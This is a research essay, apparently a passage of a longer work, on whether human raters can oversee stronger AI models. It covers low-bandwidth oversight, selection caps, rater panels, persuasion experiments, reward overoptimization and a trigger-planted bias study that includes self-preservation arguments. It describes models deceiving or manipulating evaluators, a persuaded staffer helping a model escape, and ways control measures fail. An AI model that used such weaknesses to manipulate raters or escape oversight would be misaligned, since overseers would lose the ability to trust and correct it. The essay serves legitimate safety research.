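Alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the most radical version of a reading limit in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines many copies of one careful person cooperating on a hard question. If each copy has a small chance of behaving badly on a given day, the others can outvote the one that lapses. But voting doesn't help against an argument clever enough to make a copy sabotage the group, because every copy that reads it will fall for it. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and he proposes showing each copy too little to contain one.

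The scheme divides a question among a group of people until each part is too simple to divide further. If these parts are simpler than the simplest attack that works on one person, nobody reads anything complex enough to contain an attack. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on any member. Christiano hopes to repeat the step, building groups out of groups, until no feasible attack remains.

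William Saunders (2018) named this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever they like, while a low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Christiano felt fairly safe with a set of $10^8$ inputs and unsafe with $10^{30}$, and was unsure where in between attacks would begin. Saunders calculates that this range corresponds to about 10 to 38 words of ordinary English.

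Christiano chose the lower figure partly because people could check it. Someone who tried one query every 30 seconds would get through about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would get through two million. Testers looking for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times more often than random sampling, so their search could be equivalent to $10^8$ or more random queries. Saunders argues that a person who sees only a finite set of inputs could be replaced with a table listing their response to each one. Developers could examine this table without any theory of how persuasion works.

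Length limits for ordinary raters are far from this regime. At Saunders's conversion rate, a 150-word cap still leaves roughly $10^{118}$ possible texts, too many to search for attacks. The cap has to help by lowering the base rate $p$ instead. Many manipulations need space to build trust, pile up details that nobody will check, or hide one bad step in a long chain. A cap removes those outputs before selection starts.

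But a cap also removes honest answers. Because $p$ is a share, $p$ falls only if manipulation needs more space than honest explanation does. A confident false claim can fit in ten words, while the evidence against it may take a page. Persuasion experiments that vary message length can test this directly.

### Working through a stack

Suppose a developer draws $n = 16$ answers from the base model and shows the one with the highest initial rating to five raters, who must all approve it. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer from the base model is manipulative, and $s$ the chance that a manipulative answer would fool all five raters. An exploitative answer can get through only if at least one of the 16 is both manipulative and able to fool the whole panel. The chance of that is at most $n \times p \times s$, even if the initial rating always favours the most deceptive answer.

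Suppose $p$ is 0.0001, or one output in 10,000, and a manipulative answer fools each rater with probability 0.3. If the raters err independently, all five approve it with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%.

| Assumption | Upper bound on exploitation | Per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, no panel | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| Five raters who err independently must all approve | 0.0004% | 4 |
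| The same panel, but one manipulative answer in ten fools everyone | 0.016% | 160 |

The panel cuts the bound by a factor of about 400 when raters' errors are independent, but only by about ten when one manipulative answer in ten exploits a weakness the raters share. In the last row, almost all the remaining risk comes from those answers. Adding raters doesn't reduce this risk, and even a panel of 50 would leave the bound at 0.016%. The rest of the stack still helps, because the limit on selection applies to shared weaknesses too.

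None of the figures in the table depends directly on how intelligent the model is. On this view, evaluators can give reliable feedback without outwitting the model, provided that manipulative outputs are rare to begin with, selection can multiply them only by a limited factor, and several people seldom make the same mistake. The argument can therefore fail only if its inputs are wrong, and the main objection is that stronger models will change them.

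### What the numbers assume

The base rate $p$ has to stay low as models improve. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why one might expect the base distribution to be safe. A teacher may forget to list some failures, but should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. Similarly, most of what people write is not an attempt to trick a rater, and a language model trained to imitate human writing need not try to trick raters more often as it gets better at predicting text, even if it becomes more able to manipulate them.

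The argument fails for a model that deliberately deceives evaluators to get its outputs approved. Every draw could then be manipulative, so $p$ would be close to 1 and limiting selection would achieve nothing. The argument could also fail less dramatically if developers start each new model from one already trained on earlier rounds of feedback, because the base distribution would then include the tricks those rounds rewarded.

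Lowering $n$ can offset a rising base rate only until $n$ reaches 1. If $p$ doubles with each generation, a developer can hold the bound at 0.16% by halving the number of draws each time, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. After four generations there is only one draw and nothing to select between, so ratings no longer improve the model. From then on, the limit behaves like the other hardening measures in the pessimistic argument.

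For some tasks $p$ is already high. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers on the reading task even before RLHF. If a model gets half of such questions wrong, about a fifth of its outputs would win undeserved approval. With 16 draws, the bound $np$ is then above 100% and rules out nothing. Requiring approval from five independent raters who each accept 41% of wrong answers would lower the bound to about 9%, but raters are unlikely to err independently on a plausible wrong answer. The limit on selection therefore works better against rare, extreme outputs than against the common errors that existing experiments on human raters have measured.

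Developers would also have to know $p$. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.0001, testers would have to examine about 30,000 outputs and find no manipulative ones. They would also have to recognize manipulation, which raters fail to do. Tasks with known answers avoid this problem, but using them assumes that $p$ is similar on tasks without known answers.

The second assumption, that raters' errors stay mostly independent, is more fragile than it looks in the table. Five raters who never open citations, for example, would all fall for the same invented reference. At the extremes, an average fooling rate of 0.3 could mean that each manipulative answer fools 30% of people, or that 30% of manipulative answers fool everyone. In the second case, the panel of five cuts the bound from 0.16% to only about 0.05%. A developer needs to compare the raters' verdicts on the same items to tell these cases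 apart.

Narrow outputs must also carry enough information for a sound verdict. Christiano accepts that his scheme would lose some abilities. No translator would see a whole sentence, so translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the group might know no French and could only suggest using a dictionary. He hopes the group could recover lost abilities by learning to use outside experts safely.

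Saunders quotes a description of a game that suggests a judge can decide well from very little information. Two debaters argue about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports that with a claim about the angle between two lines, and so on, until the judge looks at a single disputed pixel. Christiano played three rounds and believes that the honest side can win quite easily. The game is harder to imagine for photographs of two people who look alike, because most of us can tell such faces apart without being able to explain how. When a person's judgment depends on seeing the whole, a reading limit prevents them from using it.

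### What proponents claim

One recent list of measures for AI companies combines limits specifically to counter superhuman persuaders. It is meant for staff who talk to a new model, which might persuade them to help it escape, though many of the measures would suit raters too. A weaker model rephrases the strong model's output. Staff begin with text and add images, sound and video later. They exchange less than one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after each hour. The company may allow only proofs, code and scientific text. Only a small group, with no other access to the company's systems, talks to the model, and its members work in pairs chosen for their different backgrounds.

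Its author restricts the proposal to mildly superhuman systems and assumes that persuasion is gradual, so that no short message can take over a reader's mind. The list also depends on the assumption that someone the AI has persuaded cannot persuade colleagues as effectively. Saunders raised a similar worry about high-bandwidth oversight, where one corrupted overseer can corrupt others. The author had no superhuman persuader to test the measures against, and the list lacks a cap on selection like the one in the worked example.

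Most defenses of such limits are conditional. Taylor's bound holds if the base distribution is safe enough. In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), she derives the quantilizer as the cautious choice for someone who knows only that a score is accurate on average over the base distribution. Carey concludes that the theory gives useful guarantees only when there is a limit to how far the score can understate quality. Beirami and colleagues study how much reward best-of-n gains for a given distance from the base model, and make no safety claim.

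None of these writers claims that a fixed stack keeps human feedback safe at unlimited capability. Christiano comes closest to an unconditional claim, since he hopes to repeat his procedure until the system is secure, but Saunders stresses that Christiano does not claim the resulting agent would never take a catastrophic action. Christiano's argument works only if every question above the basic level splits into strictly simpler ones and every basic question is safe to read. It also requires a group of cooperative people to stay cooperative as a group, which he treats as an open problem. He expects that his definition of complexity, on which the comparison of $k^0$ with $k^A$ rests, is the wrong one.

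## What persuasion experiments show about stronger models, trained targets and short messages

One experiment has tried a reading limit on real people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, and in one condition limited the models to messages as short and slow as a person's. It was one of four preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting data. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a model.

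The participants gave opinions on British policy. They were not evaluators, and nobody trained a model on their answers. But the experiments measured how much better models are than people at changing human minds and how much of that advantage a simple limit removes, which games between language models cannot show.

### Models against champion debaters

In three of the experiments, each participant read a policy statement, such as "the UK should raise the state pension age", and rated their agreement on three scales from 0 to 100. They then talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something other than politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, in points on the 100-point scale, adjusted for participants' initial ratings.

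Hackenburg and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 to argue with facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in earlier research.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to elite debaters and professional canvassers. A group of 87 had come through a four-round knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, earned £30 an hour to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

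| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the models. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

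In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the model was more than three times as effective at raising donations.

In September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the researchers recontacted the participants in a follow-up they had not preregistered. The models' effect on opinions had shrunk considerably but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. The effect on donations had disappeared.

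These models qualify as superhuman persuaders in one setting, text conversation between strangers, at least compared with the people the researchers could recruit. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. A friend the listener already trusts might also do better.

### Fifty-one words at a time

In the first experiment, elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent roughly 95 seconds on each, while the models wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the models.

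The researchers first coached 43 returning debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

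This coaching trained the persuaders, not the people they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training humans does not seem to close the gap with AI in persuading others. That leaves open whether trained evaluators could get better at resisting AI persuasion.

The other approach slowed the models down, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message. Their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

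The word limit was softer than it sounds. Models obeyed a requested length only loosely, so the researchers reset the request every day to bring the overall average to the debaters' level. If a share $p$ of the conversations was complete, with an average length so far of $\bar{M}$ words, and the debaters averaged $\bar{E}$ words, the next day's target was

$$\ell = \frac{\bar{E} - p\,\bar{M}}{1-p}$$

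Suppose a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. With $\bar{E} = 51$, its target for the rest would be $(51 - 0.4 \times 60)/0.6 = 45$ words. Single messages could still run well over 51 words, so a fixed limit on the length of every answer would be a stricter rule.

For anyone who thinks stacked limits can keep feedback reliable, this is the most encouraging result in the persuasion literature. The word limit worked without anyone having to train the audience, detect manipulation or understand how the models persuade. It plausibly worked by cutting the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of warmth fell by roughly half as much. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of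 the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable difference between a model and a person. A word limit therefore reduces the number of claims, which seems to give models most of their advantage.

The same result is also concerning because the limited models tied with people who had spent about 16 paid hours preparing on issues they had chosen, and who included some of the best debaters in the world. The limited models still moved a listener by nearly 10 points, about 70% of what the unrestricted models achieved, with about one-sixth of the text. At about 6.5 messages per conversation, a restricted model wrote about 330 words and an unrestricted one some 1,900.

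Tighter limits would probably run into the same diminishing returns, because the effect grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 reduced the models' effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per halving. If that rate held at lower counts, the effect would vanish only at about one claim per conversation, and an answer with a single checkable claim is of little use on most tasks that developers want people to judge.

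The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections. An evaluator who rates one finished answer already reads at their own pace, up to the time limit. If the 92-second delay caused much of the effect, a word cap alone would help evaluators less than the headline result implies.

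The biggest unknown is whether persuasiveness per word rises with capability. The coached debaters wrote about 290 words per conversation and the length-limited models about 330, and the two had the same effect. Perhaps 300 words of argument on a policy question can persuade people only so much, in which case the limit has created a plateau where greater skill no longer helps. Or perhaps models from early 2026 happened to match champions at that length, and later models will be more persuasive. Repeating the condition with each new generation of models would distinguish these explanations, but no one seems to have published such a repeat yet.

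### Whether stronger models persuade better

The best evidence on how persuasiveness changes with model size comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. To separate the effect of size from that of later training, the researchers gave the same chat training to open models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Among these, each tenfold increase in pre-training computation added about 1.8 points of persuasion, compared with 1.6 across all the models.

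Among models that companies had fully trained themselves, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, thought to be several times larger, shifted them by 10.5, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, though the two are thought to be the same size. OpenAI's changes to the later stages of training between the two versions raised persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in scale would.

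These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the length limit could offset improvements in the models. The limit reduced the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, a model would need more than 400 times as much computation to make up the difference. A change in post-training like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o would make up most of it within a year. Both estimates come from conversations without a length limit, and models under a limit may improve more slowly.

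There is weak evidence that short messages remove a larger model's persuasive advantage. In two of the 2025 experiments, some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The reported gaps between the two formats imply that GPT-4o's message moved people by about 7.2 points and that of GPT-4.5, the larger model, by about 6.9. The evidence is weak because these figures come from different experiments and cover only two models. They also show that a 200-word answer with no follow-up, which is close to the format a cautious developer might impose, is still very persuasive.

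Newer models show no simple trend either. In *Import AI 462*, a newsletter issue summarizing the 2026 experiments, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lists Anthropic's two Claude Opus models as the strongest persuaders, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. xAI's Grok 4.20 comes last, after the much older GPT-4o. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar order among seven models on two political issues, with Claude models generally the most persuasive and Grok consistently the least. It also found that the models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. So far, differences between developers have been at least as visible as differences between generations, so a developer can't infer a model's persuasiveness from its general ability.

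That counts against the simplest pessimistic argument, in which persuasion rises automatically with intelligence, but the problem remains because RLHF is itself a form of post-training. In a 2025 experiment that came close to reproducing RLHF, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a reward model to 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the system drew at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points. It took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained heavily, the gain averaged only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models give more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

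The gains in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. Selecting the open models' replies for persuasiveness lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though nobody rewarded false statements. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Prompting it to argue with information raised its persuasiveness and cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical condition.

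False claims were probably a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and they make more mistakes as they add more. Training that rewards persuasion would therefore also increase errors, even if no one intended the model to deceive.

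The same paper points to influential theories of communication which hold that people can be persuaded only so far. None of the experiments has found where that limit lies.

### Warnings, labels and knowledge

Unlike the 2026 experiments, other research has tried to change the audience, which is closer to what a developer does when training evaluators.

A warning is the easiest protective measure. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. All 3,208 participants then talked with a model instructed to change their view. Without a warning, opinions moved about 8.4 points in the model's direction. The warning cut this movement by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). General trust in AI did not fall significantly.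 Telling some participants which side the model would argue added no detectable protection.

This is a large benefit for one paragraph of text, and it appeared with both GPT-4.1 and the newer Grok 4.5. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it measured opinions only right after the conversation.

A warning that halves persuasion doesn't stop it from growing, though. If models became twice as persuasive, a warned person would be persuaded about as much as an unwarned person is now. The warning would still halve persuasion, but the developer would be back where it started, which is close to what pessimists predict for every hardening measure.

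Labels that only identify the author do less than warnings about motive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of people who saw a label saying whether an AI or a human had written a policy message believed the label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the messages were. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, and another in which this penalty was minimal once the message fitted the reader's personality. A warning about motive may work better than a label because it gives the reader a reason to look for what the text leaves out.

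The evidence for longer training is weaker. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a game in which people play a language model and go through its stages of training, including RLHF. They compared 141 players with 133 people who watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then met a ChatGPT-4o agent that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money by any means, or steered them towards a particular hotel. Players' odds of being persuaded were 42% lower. If half of the untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would be. The confidence interval ran from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the true benefit could be very small.

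Players may have gained better judgment as well as more suspicion. Among people who paid, players gave more than the video group to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no honest purpose ($43 against $61), though these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the groups were small. The warning experiments did not test for better judgment. This is their main weakness as evidence about hardening, because an evaluator who simply trusts models less will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so Orchinik and Rand could measure how far people moved but not whether they had become better at telling good arguments from bad. They name this as work still to do and caution that warnings may act differently on factual beliefs.

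Psychologists have a longer record of studying inoculation, in which people first meet a weakened version of an argument and learn to resist the full one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to William McGuire in 1961 and proposes applying it to AI. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, who found that the protection extended to arguments the treatment had never mentioned. The finding suggests that some resistance would carry over to tricks left out of evaluators' training, which partly answers the usual objection that a model will find such tricks. But the meta-analysis predates language models, so nobody in those experiments faced a persuader that could train against an inoculated audience and keep whatever still worked.

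Knowledge of the subject helps a little. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models outdid human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more, a lead less than a quarter smaller. The experiments measured what people already knew rather than teaching them, so the difference may partly reflect other ways informed people differ. If it does carry over to evaluators, hiring better-informed raters would be worthwhile but would leave most of the gap in place.

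Raters may also have less to gain from a warning than Orchinik and Rand's participants, most of whom had no particular reason to be on guard. Wen and colleagues' screened readers had in effect already been warned, but still accepted most of the model's wrong answers after RLHF.

### Why elections have not moved

Several writers doubt that any of these results matter much outside the laboratory. Their evidence is about politics and is stronger than it first appears.

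In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for traces of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and admitted that they were not very effective. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. The polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas late persuasion by AI should have made them overestimate Democrats. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of its targets replied. Tadepalli also points to the covert influence operations that OpenAI has described. None of the five in its first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

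His explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy because participants sign up, give the model their attention and trust it by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that getting someone's attention is the hard part. Cost estimates fit this view. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes two survey experiments that estimated that persuading a voter costs $48–75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, but found that traditional methods currently work better at scale.

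In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026), a writer at the research group Forethought, extends the doubt to the models' underlying ability. He defines persuasion to include building relationships, moving crowds and deceiving people, and places current models somewhere between the median person and the median professional. He gives more weight to how little effect he sees in the world than to the experiments, which he calls contrived. He also objects to the donation result, because a gift of a few pence may not predict larger ones.

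Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many things affect an election at once, and most of the money went on advertisements, which aren't interactive. The 1.7% response rate means few people start a conversation with a campaign's chatbot, but it doesn't measure how strongly the conversation affects those who do. Linch also gives evidence that laboratories can underestimate how persuasive models are. Contractors working for OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written arguments at around the 78th percentile of human replies on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran the model on the forum, it reached about the 98th percentile, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor.

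The sceptics are probably right about elections for now, but the obstacle they describe is missing when people rate AI outputs, because evaluators have agreed to read what the model writes and are paid to read text after text carefully. Many evaluators come from the same kinds of online platform as the participants in these experiments. They normally work under the conditions that Tadepalli calls persuasion in easy mode. The effect fades over several months, but that doesn't help either, because evaluators record their verdicts within minutes and training uses those verdicts unchanged.

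### Changing an opinion and passing a wrong answer

Evaluators also differ from voters because their ratings can be wrong, and the persuasion experiments don't measure this. A statement about the pension age has no correct rating. Someone who moves 13 points after hearing good evidence may have improved their opinion, but the experiments count that shift the same way as being misled. Simon separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Exploitation requires the evaluator to be mistaken, so a lead of 4 or 8 points over human persuaders can't be converted into an exploitation rate.

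Evaluators also have things to check against, such as a source passage or a program's tests, whereas someone discussing the monarchy for 14 minutes has no answer key, and their payment doesn't depend on being right. Moving a person from a right answer to a wrong one should be harder than moving them between defensible opinions. But models have out-persuaded paid human persuaders on quiz questions with checkable answers, including when they argued for the wrong answer.

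Two findings probably do carry over to evaluators. First, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, and that people felt they had learned just as much from the inaccurate ones. If evaluators are no better at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, the problem of raters who never open citations would extend to factual claims in general.

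Small persuasive effects matter more in training than in politics, because training can amplify a slight but consistent preference among raters. If a persuasive style raised an answer's chance of being picked from 50% to 55% without making it more correct, a political campaign might barely notice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% chance corresponds to a lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20 points of reward. With optimization pressure of $\beta = 10$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the frequency of such answers, relative to the others, by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. A style that appeared in 10% of the base model's answers would then appear in about 45%.

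The length limit may help evaluators in a way that opinion experiments can't detect. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes per item, which would leave about five seconds to check each of the 37 claims in an unrestricted conversation. With 12 claims, readers would have fifteen seconds for each, enough to look up a sentence in a passage. People arguing about policy had no reason to check claims this way, so the 4.2 points measure only how much a limit weakens the persuader, not how much it helps someone who checks. Evaluators might not use the extra time well.

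## Do limits on selection and larger panels hold against stronger models?

Besides a word limit on what evaluators read, the stack in the earlier worked example had a cap on selection and a panel of five raters. Its protection depended on estimates of how often manipulative outputs occur before selection and how often one of them fools every rater. If stronger models raise either rate, the same stack protects less.

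### Reward that rises, then falls

The best-known measurements of optimization pressure come from OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when a policy optimizes harder and harder against an imperfect copy of its evaluators' judgment. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a policy against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

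Gold scores first rose and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two curves fitted the gold scores, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast real quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt. A developer who stops at 16 draws would get 79% of the largest possible improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

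Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked higher. More preference data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

Policy size is more relevant to the question of stronger models. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable model automatically exploits a fixed evaluator's mistakes more at a given level of optimization pressure. But the comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to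 manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the curves may break down for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so in that respect stronger models were less exploitative.

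None of these curves measures how often people are fooled, because the gold model stands in for the human evaluators and its verdicts count as the truth. The fall in gold scores shows a reward model departing from its evaluators but leaves out the evaluators' own errors. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A larger reward model would only copy the evaluators' mistake more faithfully.

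A follow-up asks how far a developer should optimize for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the improvement in true reward is roughly at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among outputs. (The full formula also contains a factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.) With $M$ comparisons a developer has information on at most $2M$ outputs, and the best of that many normally distributed draws lies only about $\sqrt{2\log M}$ standard deviations above the average. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained about 95–99% of the variation in the best score a policy reached.

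They advise letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. This budget is far too loose to defend against manipulation. Leaving out the factor for carry-over, 600 comparisons would justify 6.4 nats, the divergence of a best-of-1,600 selection, which can make a rare manipulative output 1,600 times as common. A developer who follows the advice avoids wasted optimization but would still need a separate, much tighter cap against rare manipulative outputs.

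### When a KL limit gives no protection

A KL limit can fail even when it is very tight. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined rewards that equal true quality plus an error, and asked how the outcome depends on the size of the rarest errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would allow:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

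Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward at a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero, while its answers are no better than the base model's. For example, suppose the chance that the error in an output's reward exceeds $x$ points is $1/x^3$, so one output in a billion has an error above 1,000 points. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by more than a point, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If it instead produces outputs with errors above a million points once in a million answers, it gains as much reward with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats.

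With light-tailed errors the trick fails, because extreme errors are so rare that favoring them increases KL divergence too much to be worthwhile. If the errors are also independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty improves the answers without limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary model-written text looked approximately normal, which is light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the base model that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence from that model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so a heavy tail may still exist. They also suspect that real errors depend on quality, and that this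 dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw scores fall.

A cap on selection does not have this weakness, because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. But the cap only limits the damage, and the selected answer may be no better than an ordinary one. Kwa and colleagues show that when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, raising the minimum score for keeping an output eventually brings average quality back to the base model's level.

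Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents the failure. A rater's mark out of ten is bounded, but a score fitted to comparisons need not be. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an output that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score always improves the fit slightly. An input that could override a person's judgment would win every comparison. Clipping scores would remove the problem, but an excellent answer would then get the same reward as a very good one.

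### Biases that come attached to quality

The cap on selection assumes that unwanted outputs are rare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies a model whose unwanted outputs are common and also tend to be its better answers.

Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not, while the reverse occurred in 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave similar figures (36% and 1.3%). GPT-4.1 did not favor the keyword itself, since it chose the answer without it 79% of the time when the answers had similar content.

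Reinforcement learning on these preferences and direct preference training each raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. Best-of-16 sampling raised it less. The table compares the best-of-16 results with the worst case that the selection bound allows, $1-(1-p)^{16}$.

| Link between bias and quality | Biased answers with one draw | Best of 16 | Worst case for best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
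| Strong, on prompts with the trigger words | 20% | 60% | 97% |
| Strong, on all prompts | 45.4% | 97.2% | 99.99% |
| Weak | 11.0% | 33.2% | 85% |

All three results are within the bound, but that isn't reassuring at base rates this high. Selection did not amplify the bias when biased and unbiased answers were about equally good. Hahm and colleagues found the same amplification for nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and arguments for the model's own preservation. Amplification also appeared when they selected with four outside reward models that, other things equal, preferred answers without the keyword.

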